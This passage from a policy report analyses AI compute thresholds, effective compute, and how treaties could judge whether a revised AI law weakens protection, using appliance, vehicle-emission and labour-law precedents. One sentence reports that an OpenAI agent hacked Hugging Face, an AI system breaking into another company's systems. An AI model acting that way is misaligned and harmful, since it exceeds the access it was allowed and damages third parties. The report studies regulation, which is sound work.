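| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 182 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2,460 |

In the third year, the frontier rule does not cover a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations. Its effective compute is 27 times that figure, or 1.35 × 10^28, which is 1,350 times the level that originally worried legislators. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the two thresholds end up differing by a factor of almost 20,000.

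The advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 fits the frontier column well. The pool of experts finished its work in June 2025, eighteen months after the December 2023 agreement on the AI Act, which is long enough for a tenfold increase.

A frontier rule is useful because nobody knows what the next generation of models will be able to do, and the rule makes developers examine each generation when it appears. But it gives little protection against a known danger when the models that pose it become cheaper to build. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so after twenty better models have come out.

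### A test for recalibration

The definition of effective compute leads to a more general test. It is a derivation, and no law or treaty contains it. Let K(t) be the effective compute at which a model's risk becomes unacceptable in year t. If A(t) is the gain in efficiency since the reference year, a developer reaches that level with K(t)/A(t) actual operations. The threshold that serves the purpose is therefore

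T(t) = K(t)/A(t)

If society can cope with exactly what it could in the reference year, K stays constant and the threshold has to fall as A rises. The threshold should rise only if K has grown by a larger factor than A. Raising it is recalibration if the increase is no larger than the growth of K/A, and regression otherwise.

A tenfold increase over three years therefore needs strong evidence. If efficiency tripled each year, A is 27, and K must have grown 270-fold to justify the increase. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, K must have grown 2,160-fold. With efficiency tripling each year, the effective compute of the largest training runs would have grown 2,460-fold over the same period (4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year). At that rate, 270-fold growth takes a little over two years. Society would therefore have to be as safe with a given model now as it was three years ago with one about two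 years less advanced.

The frontier rule also fits the formula, with K growing by 13.5 times a year. Using this rule means assuming that the acceptable level of capability rises exactly as fast as the best models improve. That could be true in some year by coincidence, but there is no reason to expect it.

The test uses a single K, but each danger has its own, and the threshold has to follow the lowest. If banks and hospitals have learned to repel AI-assisted break-ins but nobody has done much about pathogens, K for pathogens sets the threshold. K can also fall, for instance when companies give models control of more machinery, or when new tools let an old model do things it could not do before.

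### Evidence that society has adapted

Nobody can measure K directly, and A is very uncertain. A government could still offer several kinds of evidence that K has grown.

The most direct evidence would come from assessing the models that the higher threshold would exempt. Erben and colleagues suggest that if evaluations of covered models keep finding minimal risk, the threshold is probably too low. The evaluators would need current tools and enough time, because weak tests can miss risks.

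To compare attack with defence, testers could have a team of hackers use a current model near the threshold to attack a copy of a typical hospital network, then repeat the exercise with a 2023 model and a 2023 network. If the hackers succeed less often with the current model and network, defences have improved faster than the model. For biological risks, officials could check whether companies that make DNA to order screen every customer, and whether the screening stops a test order for something dangerous.

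A few years without a disaster would prove little, because disasters are rare even under a bad rule. But a serious incident is good evidence that K has not grown enough. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July. This seems to be the incident Anthropic's Sam McCandlish meant when he said, in the statement IT之家 reported, that a threshold of 10^26 had left an incident outside the rules. If it fell outside them because of the model's training compute, a model below 10^26 could already break into another company's systems.

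Some evidence only appears to show adaptation. A government might point out that anyone can already download an equally capable model, so imposing duties on another achieves little. This could be a good reason to drop the duties, but it would mean that the rule can no longer reduce the risk, and people would be no safer than before.

### Whether a shortage of staff can justify the label

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people two months. The unit could then do 36 a year if it did nothing else. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the unit tried to evaluate them all, most of the evaluations would be poor, and the public might be safer if it evaluated twenty thoroughly.

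But the unit can choose its twenty without any change to the threshold. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on developers. Developers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not an official has time to read the paperwork. Raising the threshold also ends these duties for models that fall below the new one, though the duties require very little work from the regulator.

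The government also decides how many staff the regulator has. If a staff shortage made a higher threshold count as recalibration, a government could cut the regulator's budget one year and raise the threshold the next, and both steps would look reasonable. In the formula, the number of staff affects neither K nor A. A shortage may be a good reason to raise the threshold, but the change is still a regression if the models it exempts are dangerous. An honest government would call it a regression and set a date for reversing it once the regulator has hired more people.

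An exception might be a duty that works only if the regulator acts on it, such as a duty to file notice of a coming training run when the regulator has no time to read the notices. Dropping that duty does not reduce protection today, but if the regulator later gained staff, it would have no notices to read.

### The dispute in the EU

Both sides can quote the EU AI Act. Paragraph 3 of *Article 51* (2024) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". That phrase and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, suggest a threshold that follows the frontier. But the same paragraph lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that might require a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to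 keep covering the same abilities. More efficient hardware makes larger runs affordable, which is a reason to raise the threshold only if the aim is to follow the frontier.

A Commission lawyer could therefore defend a higher threshold as faithful to the Act even if a safety researcher showed that it left people less protected. Under an agreement that compares levels of protection, the higher threshold would have to count as a regression unless K had grown.

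The governments that want a change have been less concerned with either question. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. A higher threshold could help the French company Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations. Its two listed models used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Easing the burden on companies can be worthwhile, but it does not make a model less dangerous, and other parties to an agreement would worry about a government giving relief to its own companies.

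Some independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. They wanted to combine it with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. Article 52(2) of the Act already provides a limited one, which lets a developer try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Making this easier would let regulators exempt weak models case by case, based on evidence, without also exempting strong models that used the same amount of compute.

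The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. In July 2025 it preferred to keep the change separate from its broader simplification of digital rules, and it planned to brief national governments that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months.

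### How many models each figure would catch

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. It had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. It included the other eight, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because of their performance and their developers' resources. Counting from that list gives the ranges below, which depend on how many of those eight models exceed each figure.

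| Threshold | Models above it, by estimate | If all eight others exceed it too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 25 | 33 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 11 | 19 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 10 |

If the aim was to catch 10 to 20 models, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have done so at the time, while 10^26 would probably have caught too few. This comparison is rough because many of the estimates come from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and because the list includes models that were already two years old.

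Erben and colleagues were allowing for growth, and on the forecasts of the time, a 10^26 threshold would soon have covered many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds. Such counts are an unreliable basis for planning, since Erben and colleagues' own forecasts for the number above 10^25, at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

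### The 10^26 advice after the 2026 disclosure

The case for 10^26 assumed that the most capable models would also use the most compute. IT之家 reports McCandlish's disclosure that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, which undermines that assumption. If the EU had adopted the recommended figure, its presumption would have missed some of the 10 to 20 most advanced models in the world, the group Erben and colleagues wanted to catch.

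A commenter on backslashN's page originally estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of those models were probably below 10^26. Epoch AI's count may also be too high. One of its two estimates above 10^26 was a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. If Opus 4 was actually below 10^26, that leaves xAI's Grok-3 as the only model on the list with an estimate above the proposed threshold.

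The advice may still have been reasonable in 2025. Erben and colleagues had warned that efficiency gains might overtake the growth of training runs, and that the threshold would then have to come down. Anthropic's figures suggest this has happened at one leading company. Other developers may train less efficiently, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their data. But a threshold also has to catch the efficient developers, whom it is most likely to miss.

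The complaint that the present threshold covers old models is still fair. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the threshold, although newer models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. But raising the threshold is a poor remedy, because any threshold that exempts GPT-4 also exempts a model trained with the same compute three years later. If efficiency tripled each year, the later model has 27 times GPT-4's effective compute.

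Legislators could instead attach dates to the threshold, so that a model trained in 2026 faces a lower threshold than one trained in 2023. This follows from the formula, since A depends on when the developer trained the model. Dated thresholds would be more complicated than a single number, but a company that can train a frontier model can follow a table with one row per year.

### Designating models below the line

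A higher threshold would not put smaller models entirely beyond the AI Act. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the models the Act presumes to pose such risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Erben and colleagues rely on this power to argue that the threshold does not have to be perfect.

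Designation replaces only part of what the threshold does. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. The duties then apply unless the developer can show that the model is harmless. To designate a model below the threshold, officials have to notice it, gather evidence of what it can do and defend their decision, probably after people have started using it.

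All of that takes staff, so a government that raised its threshold because it had too few evaluators would need those same evaluators to find the dangerous models it had just exempted. The Commission put the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis, so the rules for designation may not become clearer soon.

Reviewers of a higher threshold could reasonably give a country some credit for having the power to designate individual models. The amount of credit should depend on how many models the country has designated and how long each decision took.

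### Who may change the number

Laws differ in who can move the threshold, and one American bill allows movement in only one direction.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | Up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, with yearly advice from an agency | Up or down |
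| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The government, by presidential decree | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | The regulator | Up only |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions to keep them applying to models and developers at the frontier. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department will have to decide what "frontier" means when some of the best models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature can ignore the advice. The process is slow, but changing the threshold requires a public vote in the legislature, and the published recommendation will show whether the experts agreed with the change.

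South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The government can therefore update the threshold as the technology changes without waiting for parliament. It could also raise the threshold tenfold and the statute would read the same, so the baseline for a country like South Korea has to include its decrees.

The FRONTIER Act's one-way clause makes sense only if K always grows at least as fast as A. The regulator could raise a threshold that had become too strict, but lowering one that had become too lax would take an act of Congress. The reverse clause, which would let the regulator lower the threshold quickly but require a vote to raise it, would suit a no-backsliding rule better.

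None of these clauses requires the government to say which abilities the threshold should cover, so a reviewer can check that the government followed the procedure but not that the new threshold serves the same purpose as the old one. It would help if each change came with even very rough estimates of how much K and A had grown, because other parties could then challenge the estimates.

### Leaving the threshold alone

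The formula also applies when a government leaves its threshold unchanged. A threshold of 10^25 that was right three years ago is still right only if K has grown exactly as much as A, which means 27-fold at the slower rate. If K has grown less, the same threshold protects people less than it did then.

There are good reasons not to treat an unchanged compute threshold as a breach of a no-backsliding rule. Such a rule compares a new policy with the one it replaces, and here there is no new policy, so the comparison would find no difference in how today's models are treated. A government also can't amend its law whenever someone publishes a new estimate of efficiency, because the estimates differ so widely. Developers may even feel that an unchanged law is getting stricter, because their training runs are growing and bring more models under it each year.

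Failing to change a threshold can also count as regression if the baseline policy includes a duty to update it. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary. If its own review found dangerous models below 10^25 floating-point operations and it neither lowered the threshold nor designated the models, it would be failing to apply its own law. The EU-UK trade agreement already treats poor enforcement as a weakening of protection, and an AI agreement could do the same. California's legislature has no duty to act on the advice it receives, so the same inaction there would not breach the law.

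That would be unfair to the EU, which would risk a breach because it had promised more. An agreement could avoid this by requiring every party, at each review, to test a few of the most capable models just below its threshold and publish the results. If the tests found abilities that the threshold was supposed to catch, the party would have to lower it, cover those models in some other way, or explain why they no longer posed an unacceptable risk. If it did none of these, the other parties could treat its inaction like a vote to raise the threshold.

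## Dominance: stronger somewhere and weaker nowhere

After reviewers have ranked each part of a new policy against the old one, and decided whether its compute threshold is a recalibration or a regression, they still need a verdict on the whole policy. The most cautious method is to call the new policy stronger only if it is stronger on at least one dimension and weaker on none. Decision theorists call this relation dominance.

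### Policies that have no ranking

Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the ranks of policies P and Q on dimension i, for i = 1, …, k, with higher ranks for stronger provisions. P is at least as strong as Q if pᵢ ≥ qᵢ for every i. P dominates Q if it is at least as strong as Q and pᵢ > qᵢ for at least one i. P and Q are incomparable if each ranks higher than the other on some dimension.

Mathematicians call this kind of relation a partial order. As in an ordinary ranking, if P is at least as strong as Q, and Q is at least as strong as R, then P is at least as strong as R. But some pairs of policies can't be ranked against each other, which is different from a tie, where two policies have the same rank on every dimension.

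The table ranks an old policy and three possible successors on ordinal scales from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Scope | Thresholds | Testing | Enforcement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | |
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A dominates the old policy |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | The old policy dominates B |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Incomparable |

Successor A adds outside testing and changes nothing else. Successor B only raises the compute threshold, with no evidence that the exempted models are safe. Successor C resembles the hypothetical revision at the beginning of this report, which covered internal models and added outside tests but raised the threshold and cut the fines.

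### "Not weaker" and "at least as strong"

"Not weaker" and "at least as strong" mean the same thing on a single scale, just as someone who is not shorter than her brother is at least as tall as he is. They can differ in a partial order. C is not weaker than the old policy, because the old policy does not dominate it, but C is not at least as strong either. Whether a treaty allows mixed revisions therefore depends on which phrase it uses.

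| New policy | "Must not be weaker" | "Must be at least as strong" | "Must be stronger" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A no-backsliding rule requires very little if it forbids only new policies that are weaker on some dimension and stronger on none. A government could abolish every fine and inspection and still comply, as long as it also began requiring developers to publish a yearly summary of their safety work. If the rule instead requires the new policy to be at least as strong on every dimension, loosening a single clause would breach it.

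The lenient version also has a two-step loophole. A government first replaces the old policy with C, which passes. It later replaces C with B, which also passes, because B has higher fines than C and so C does not dominate it. Yet the old policy does dominate B, so replacing it directly with B would have been a breach. Drafters could close the loophole by comparing each revision with every earlier policy, back to the baseline. The strict version doesn't need this, because if each policy is at least as strong as the one before it, the last must be at least as strong as the first.

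A progression rule has the same ambiguity. "Must be stronger" most naturally requires dominance, which C lacks. But C would pass if a treaty asked for a policy that "is not weaker and contains an improvement". It seems safest to avoid both phrases and say that the new policy may not rank lower on any of the listed dimensions and, under a progression rule, must also rank higher on at least one.

### What speaks for the strict test

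The parties can judge dominance without agreeing on weights, such as how many inspections would make up for a lower fine. If A dominates the old policy, any score that adds up the four parts with positive weights ranks A higher. So a government that cares mostly about testing and one that cares mostly about fines can both accept the result.

The dominance test also requires judging only whether the new policy is stronger, weaker or the same on each criterion, not by how much. That is often the most anyone can judge about testing duties or enforcement powers. Listing the same criterion twice doesn't change the result, whereas in a weighted score it would count double.

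The strict test is also hard to game by trading one requirement for another. A minister who loosens a testing duty to please a large developer can't make the new policy pass by requiring more reporting forms.

### How often it gives a verdict

Dividing a policy into finer dimensions makes a clear verdict less likely. Suppose a revision is equally likely to raise or lower each of k dimensions, independently of the others. The chance that all of them rise is 1/2ᵏ, as is the chance that all of them fall, so the chance of a clear verdict is 2/2ᵏ.

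Most real amendments leave most of a law unchanged, so the last column is based on each dimension having a three-in-four chance of staying the same and a one-in-eight chance each of rising or falling. It excludes revisions that change nothing.

| Dimensions | Every dimension changes | Most stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Always | Always |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 79% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 44% |

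The changes in a revision are not independent. A government that wants to deregulate may cut everything at once, as President Trump did when he cancelled the 2023 order on AI, and dominance then immediately shows that the new policy is weaker. Dominance fails to give an answer mostly for large packages that governments negotiate with several interest groups, where each group has won something. These are also the revisions that other countries are most likely to need to judge.

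### Who draws up the list

Whether one policy dominates another can depend on how finely the evaluator divides them into dimensions. Suppose a revision halves the maximum fine and gives the regulator a new power to inspect laboratories. The government treats enforcement as one dimension, judges that the inspection power outweighs the lower fine, and announces that the new policy dominates the old one. The opposition treats fines and inspections as separate dimensions and finds the two policies incomparable.

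The government still weighed gains against losses, but it did so inside one dimension, where nobody else could see it. Splitting that dimension reveals the trade-off. However, further splitting can't rank two policies that were already incomparable, and a determined critic can usually find some detail that got worse. Anyone who picks the dimensions after reading the revision can therefore influence the verdict.

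An agreement could fix the list of dimensions in advance, with instructions for ranking policies on each one. That would stop most of the manipulation, but the list would omit dangers that the drafters did not foresee. The parties could add dimensions at a regular review, before any of them knew which revisions would fail the test under the new list.

### When a small loss blocks a large gain

A strict rule can also block revisions that nearly everybody would welcome. Suppose a law requires developers to send every incident report to two ministries, one of which never reads them. Parliament then passes a bill that drops the unread copy and gives the other ministry the power to halt a dangerous model. If reporting is one of the dimensions and the new law ranks slightly lower on it, the bill breaks the rule.

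The government would probably keep the useless duty and pass the rest. One such duty does little damage, but after twenty years the law might contain dozens, and staff who could be testing models would be filing copies. The expense would also turn companies and ministers against the agreement.

### Protected dimensions, priorities and tolerance bands

One fix is to apply the strict test only to a short list of protected dimensions. An AI agreement might protect coverage of the most capable models, independent testing of those models, and some authority's power to stop them. The other dimensions could get stronger or weaker. Each revision would then either pass or fail. If every dimension were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a rule that protected three dimensions would pass one revision in eight, while a rule that protected ten would pass one in 1,024.

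A dominance rule can lead a government to weaken whatever the list leaves out. For example, a government forbidden to weaken its testing duty could cut the budget of the office that reads the results.

Another repair is a priority ordering. Reviewers compare the two policies on the most important dimension and look at the next one only if the first is tied. This always gives a verdict, but the verdict depends heavily on the order. C differs from the old policy on all four dimensions, so whichever comes first decides the verdict, and C wins under the 12 of 24 possible orderings that begin with scope or testing. A priority ordering also lets the smallest gain on the top dimension outweigh any loss on the others. If testing came first, a policy that added one test and repealed every fine could count as stronger. Several governments probably wouldn't agree to such a rule.

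Tolerance bands let reviewers ignore losses below a stated size. They suit dimensions measured in numbers, such as fines, budgets and starting dates. With a band of 5 percent, cutting the maximum fine from 6 percent of revenue to 5.8 percent would not count as a loss. On dimensions that have only ranks, 5 percent has no clear meaning. The bands also need a baseline that doesn't drop with each new policy, because small losses add up.

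A short protected list with narrow bands for its numerical items is probably the most usable of these. Some trade-offs, such as a large gain in testing against a moderate loss on a protected power, would still require judging the size of each change.

### One protected dimension in American appliance law

American law has had a rule close to the simplest possible case for almost forty years. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 is the basis for national efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and furnaces. In 1987 Congress added a clause, now at 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), that bars the Secretary of Energy from amending a standard in a way that raises a product's maximum allowable energy use or lowers its "minimum required energy efficiency". The clause also bars raising the maximum allowable water use, but only for showerheads, faucets, toilets and urinals.

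The Department of Energy must review each standard about every six years. The review can lead only to a stricter standard or to no change (Congressional Research Service, *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, 2026). The clause is therefore a no-backsliding rule, not a progression rule. In February, for example, the Department of Energy (2026) kept its standard for small electric motors unchanged because a stricter one would not have been cost-effective.

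The main court case is the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), about air conditioners. On 22 January 2001, two days after President Bush took office, the department published a stricter standard that it had prepared under President Clinton. Manufacturers had to meet it by 2006. Within two weeks the department postponed the rule's effective date, and it later replaced the standard with a looser one. For heat pumps, the standards had two measures of efficiency, SEER for cooling and HSPF for heating.

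| Heat pumps (split systems) | SEER | HSPF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level set by Congress in 1987 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Rule of January 2001 | 13 | 7.7 |
| Replacement of May 2002 | 12 | 7.4 |

The replacement dominates the 1987 level, and the 2001 rule dominates the replacement. The numbers made both comparisons clear, so the case depended on which of the two earlier standards was the baseline. The department argued that the 2001 rule had never become the baseline, because the department had suspended the rule before it took effect. The Second Circuit disagreed and held that a standard counts from the day of publication. Otherwise the department could escape the clause at any time by postponing the effective date, which it set itself. The ruling supports setting the baseline of an AI agreement to include duties that have not yet taken effect.

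Even here, the rule has one dimension only if the two efficiency measures move in the same direction. If the department had chosen 12 SEER and 8.0 HSPF, cooling would have become less efficient and heating more efficient, and the phrase "minimum required energy efficiency" does not make clear whether that counts as a reduction.

### The dispute since 2025

In May 2025 the department announced 24 actions to loosen or remove efficiency and water standards. Its main defence is again about the baseline. It argues that the clause protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo anything it added later. External power supplies would return to 2007 levels, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Rescission of Conservation Standards for Several Covered Products* (2025). A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would return ovens to a 1987 rule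 that bans constantly burning pilot lights on gas ovens with an electrical cord.

Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) gives the best textual reply, which is that the clause applies to every "covered product", including products the department added itself. Congress set no level for those, so the required minimum can only be the department's own standard. The 2004 ruling also seems hard to reconcile with the department's reading, since the replacement heat pump standard was well above the 1987 level and the court still struck it down. In the department's favor, the court itself quoted a 1987 Senate report, according to which new standards may not be less than "those established by the legislation". Other appeals courts also don't have to follow the Second Circuit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program*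 (2025) found little other case law on the clause.

The department also argues that rescinding a standard does not count as prescribing an amended one, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* (2025). On that reading, the department could not lower a standard by 1 percent but could rescind it entirely. Congress set no level for battery chargers, so rescinding their standard would leave no standard at all. In *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), the department asks for comments on whether the clause covers battery chargers.

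Narrowing the scope of regulation has turned out to be easier than lowering the standards. The Congressional Research Service counts 21 of the 24 actions as proposals, one as a request for information and two as final rules. One final rule withdrew the decision that had made "miscellaneous gas products" a covered product, and the other repealed the definition of a showerhead. Neither lowered a numerical standard. The clause protects how strict a standard is, but not which products are regulated. Any short list of protections has this weakness, because a government can still weaken whatever the list omits.

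### How well the clause has held

The clause has probably slowed the rollback. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Zero Based Regulating NOPR Comments* concerns a separate 2026 plan to end many of the department's regulations. The project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, believes the department left those standards out of the plan because it saw no lawful way to include them. Even that plan has stalled. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reported in July that the department had withdrawn the fast-track version and still had to finish the ordinary one.

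Some of the regulated companies also value stability. Walton (2026) reports in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that manufacturers support the department's plan for a more predictable way of setting standards, but told it not to "apply retroactively to standards already finalized". A company that has already redesigned its washing machines gains little if a competitor may sell the old kind again. Legal Planet adds that a ban on backsliding gives companies a reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, since they can't lobby the department for a lower standard.

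The department, however, argues that a standard can make economic sense when officials adopt it and stop making sense later. Forecasts do go wrong. In 2016 the department estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, and in 2021 it reduced the estimate to 0.25. The clause does not let the department use such an error as a reason to loosen a standard it has already adopted.

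The clause also does not keep standards rising. In July 2026 the department proposed that a new standard should normally have to cut a product's energy use by 10 percent or save 2 quadrillion units of energy over 30 years. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents the plan as a way to protect consumer choice. The Congressional Research Service applied an earlier cut-off of 0.3 quadrillion units to the 26 rules from 2013 to 2017 and found that 14 failed, though those 14 accounted for only 8 percent of the energy saved.

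Courts and Congress can also remove standards, because the clause binds only the Secretary. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld stricter standards for furnaces and water heaters, and told the lower court to reconsider now that the administration intends to revise them (Law360, *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*). In August an appeals court threw out the standards for stoves and ovens because the department had bypassed public comment (KSL, *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*). Congress cancelled three other standards in 2025 by special resolutions. In February 2026 the House passed H.R. 4626, which would let the Secretary revoke standards, and the bill went to a Senate committee.

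An international agreement could reach further, because a treaty binds the whole state, so a repeal by parliament would count as much as one by a minister. Its drafters would still have to decide what happens when a court annuls a safety rule for a procedural mistake. Treating the annulment as a breach would punish a government for obeying its courts. The drafters could instead keep the annulled rule in the baseline and give the government a fixed period, perhaps a year, to adopt it again properly.

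## Letting gains offset losses: overall tests and weighted scores

A dominance test gives no result for a revision that adds outside testing but cuts fines. Offsetting does, because a gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another, but somebody has to weigh the two. Courts have usually done this by asking whether a law as a whole still protects people as well as before, while statisticians use numerical scores and weights.

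### California's car standards

In 1977, the United States switched from a dominance test to an overall test for California's emission standards for new vehicles. The Clean Air Act has barred states from setting their own such standards since 1967, but it lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, because California had started controlling air pollution a decade before the federal government. At first, California's standards had to be at least as strict as the federal ones in every respect. Any car that met California's standards therefore also met the federal ones, as *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1979 appeals court ruling, explains.

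That test didn't suit California, whose main problem was smog. The state wanted tight limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and would accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide because engineers then found it hard to reduce both at once. Congress changed the wording so that California's standards must be "in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones. A strict limit on one pollutant can therefore make up for a lax limit on another.

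The Act does not specify how to weigh nitrogen oxide against carbon monoxide. California makes that judgment, and the EPA can reject it only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which means roughly that no sensible official could have reached it. The EPA can also refuse a waiver if California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with another section of the Act. According to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and denied only one in full. It denied that one in 2008 on the ground that California did not need the standards, rather than under the aggregate test.

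We can learn little from this record about how the test would work on a government that wanted to loosen its rules, because California has mostly used its waivers to set stricter rules than the federal government. A lenient test does little harm when a state is trying to be strict. But a government that wanted to help its AI developers could use the same leniency to claim that a small gain in reporting makes up for a large loss in testing.

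The aggregate test is still in the statute, but the federal government has found a way to cancel waivers without applying it. In February 2025 the EPA relabelled three waivers as "rules", which allowed Congress to repeal them by simple majority without anyone having to find that California's standards protected people less than the federal ones. President Trump signed the repeals that June. The Climate Litigation Database records that California and ten other states sued the same day, and the case is still pending. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers. Judge Beryl Howell ruled on 2 September that this was probably unlawful and blocked it, and the administration appealed two weeks later (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling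 in November, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

### Temporary workers in Greece and Italy

The EU has applied an overall test to changes in a country's law over time, which is closer to what a no-backsliding rule needs. A 1999 directive set minimum protections for workers on fixed-term contracts. Its drafters worried that governments with stronger laws would use it as an excuse to cut protections to that minimum. Under Clause 8(3), implementing the agreement behind the directive is therefore not a valid ground for "reducing the general level of protection afforded to workers" in the field it covers.

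The main case on the clause is Angelidaki, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2009. The Greek court read a 1920 Greek law as allowing a worker whose employer misused temporary contracts to fill a permanent job to have the contract treated as permanent. A 2004 decree took this remedy away from most public-sector workers, but it also required objective reasons for renewing a temporary contract and limited the number of renewals and the contracts' total length.

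The European judges held that a national court has to compare all of a country's law on fixed-term contracts before and after the change. Only a reduction large enough to affect that law overall breaches the clause. New limits on renewals could therefore offset the lost remedy, but only to the extent that they were new to Greek law. Greek law also still had to provide the directive's minimum protections, whatever it offered elsewhere.

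In 2010, the European Court of Justice decided *Francesca Sorge v Poste Italiane SpA*. Sorge had temporarily covered for absent delivery staff at the Italian post office. Until 2001, Italian law required a replacement worker's contract to name the absent worker and explain the absence, which helped the replacement check that the vacancy was genuine. The new law dropped this requirement, but it required a written reason for every fixed-term contract, not just for replacements as before. So workers like Sorge lost some information, while other temporary workers gained some.

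The court said Italy could do this if other safeguards made up for the loss, or if the loss affected only a small share of temporary workers. It left the Italian court to decide whether either was true. Even if the Italian court had found against the government, it could not have set the new law aside, because the clause is too vague for individuals to rely on directly. It could only interpret Italian law to fit the directive as far as the wording of that law allowed.

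The allowance for small groups would be dangerous in AI policy, because a revision that exempted only the country's three most capable models could remove most of the law's protection. An agreement that excused losses to a "limited category" would need to define "limited" by the risk the category carries.

The clause also covers only reductions connected with carrying out the directive. If a government cuts protection for another reason, such as preserving competitive recruitment to the civil service, the clause does not apply, however large the cut. The trade clauses that forbid weakening a law only when the aim is to encourage trade have the same gap.

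### A new way of measuring ozone

An overall test is harder to apply when the new policy measures something different from the old one. The most instructive case is *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The old American limit on ozone, a main ingredient of smog, was 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. In 1997 the EPA decided that long exposure was more harmful than short peaks and replaced that limit with 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours.

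An eight-hour average smooths out the peaks, so lowering the number from 0.12 to 0.08 does not by itself make the limit stricter. The EPA had estimated that 0.09 over eight hours would give about the same protection as the old limit, so only the step from 0.09 to 0.08 actually tightened it.

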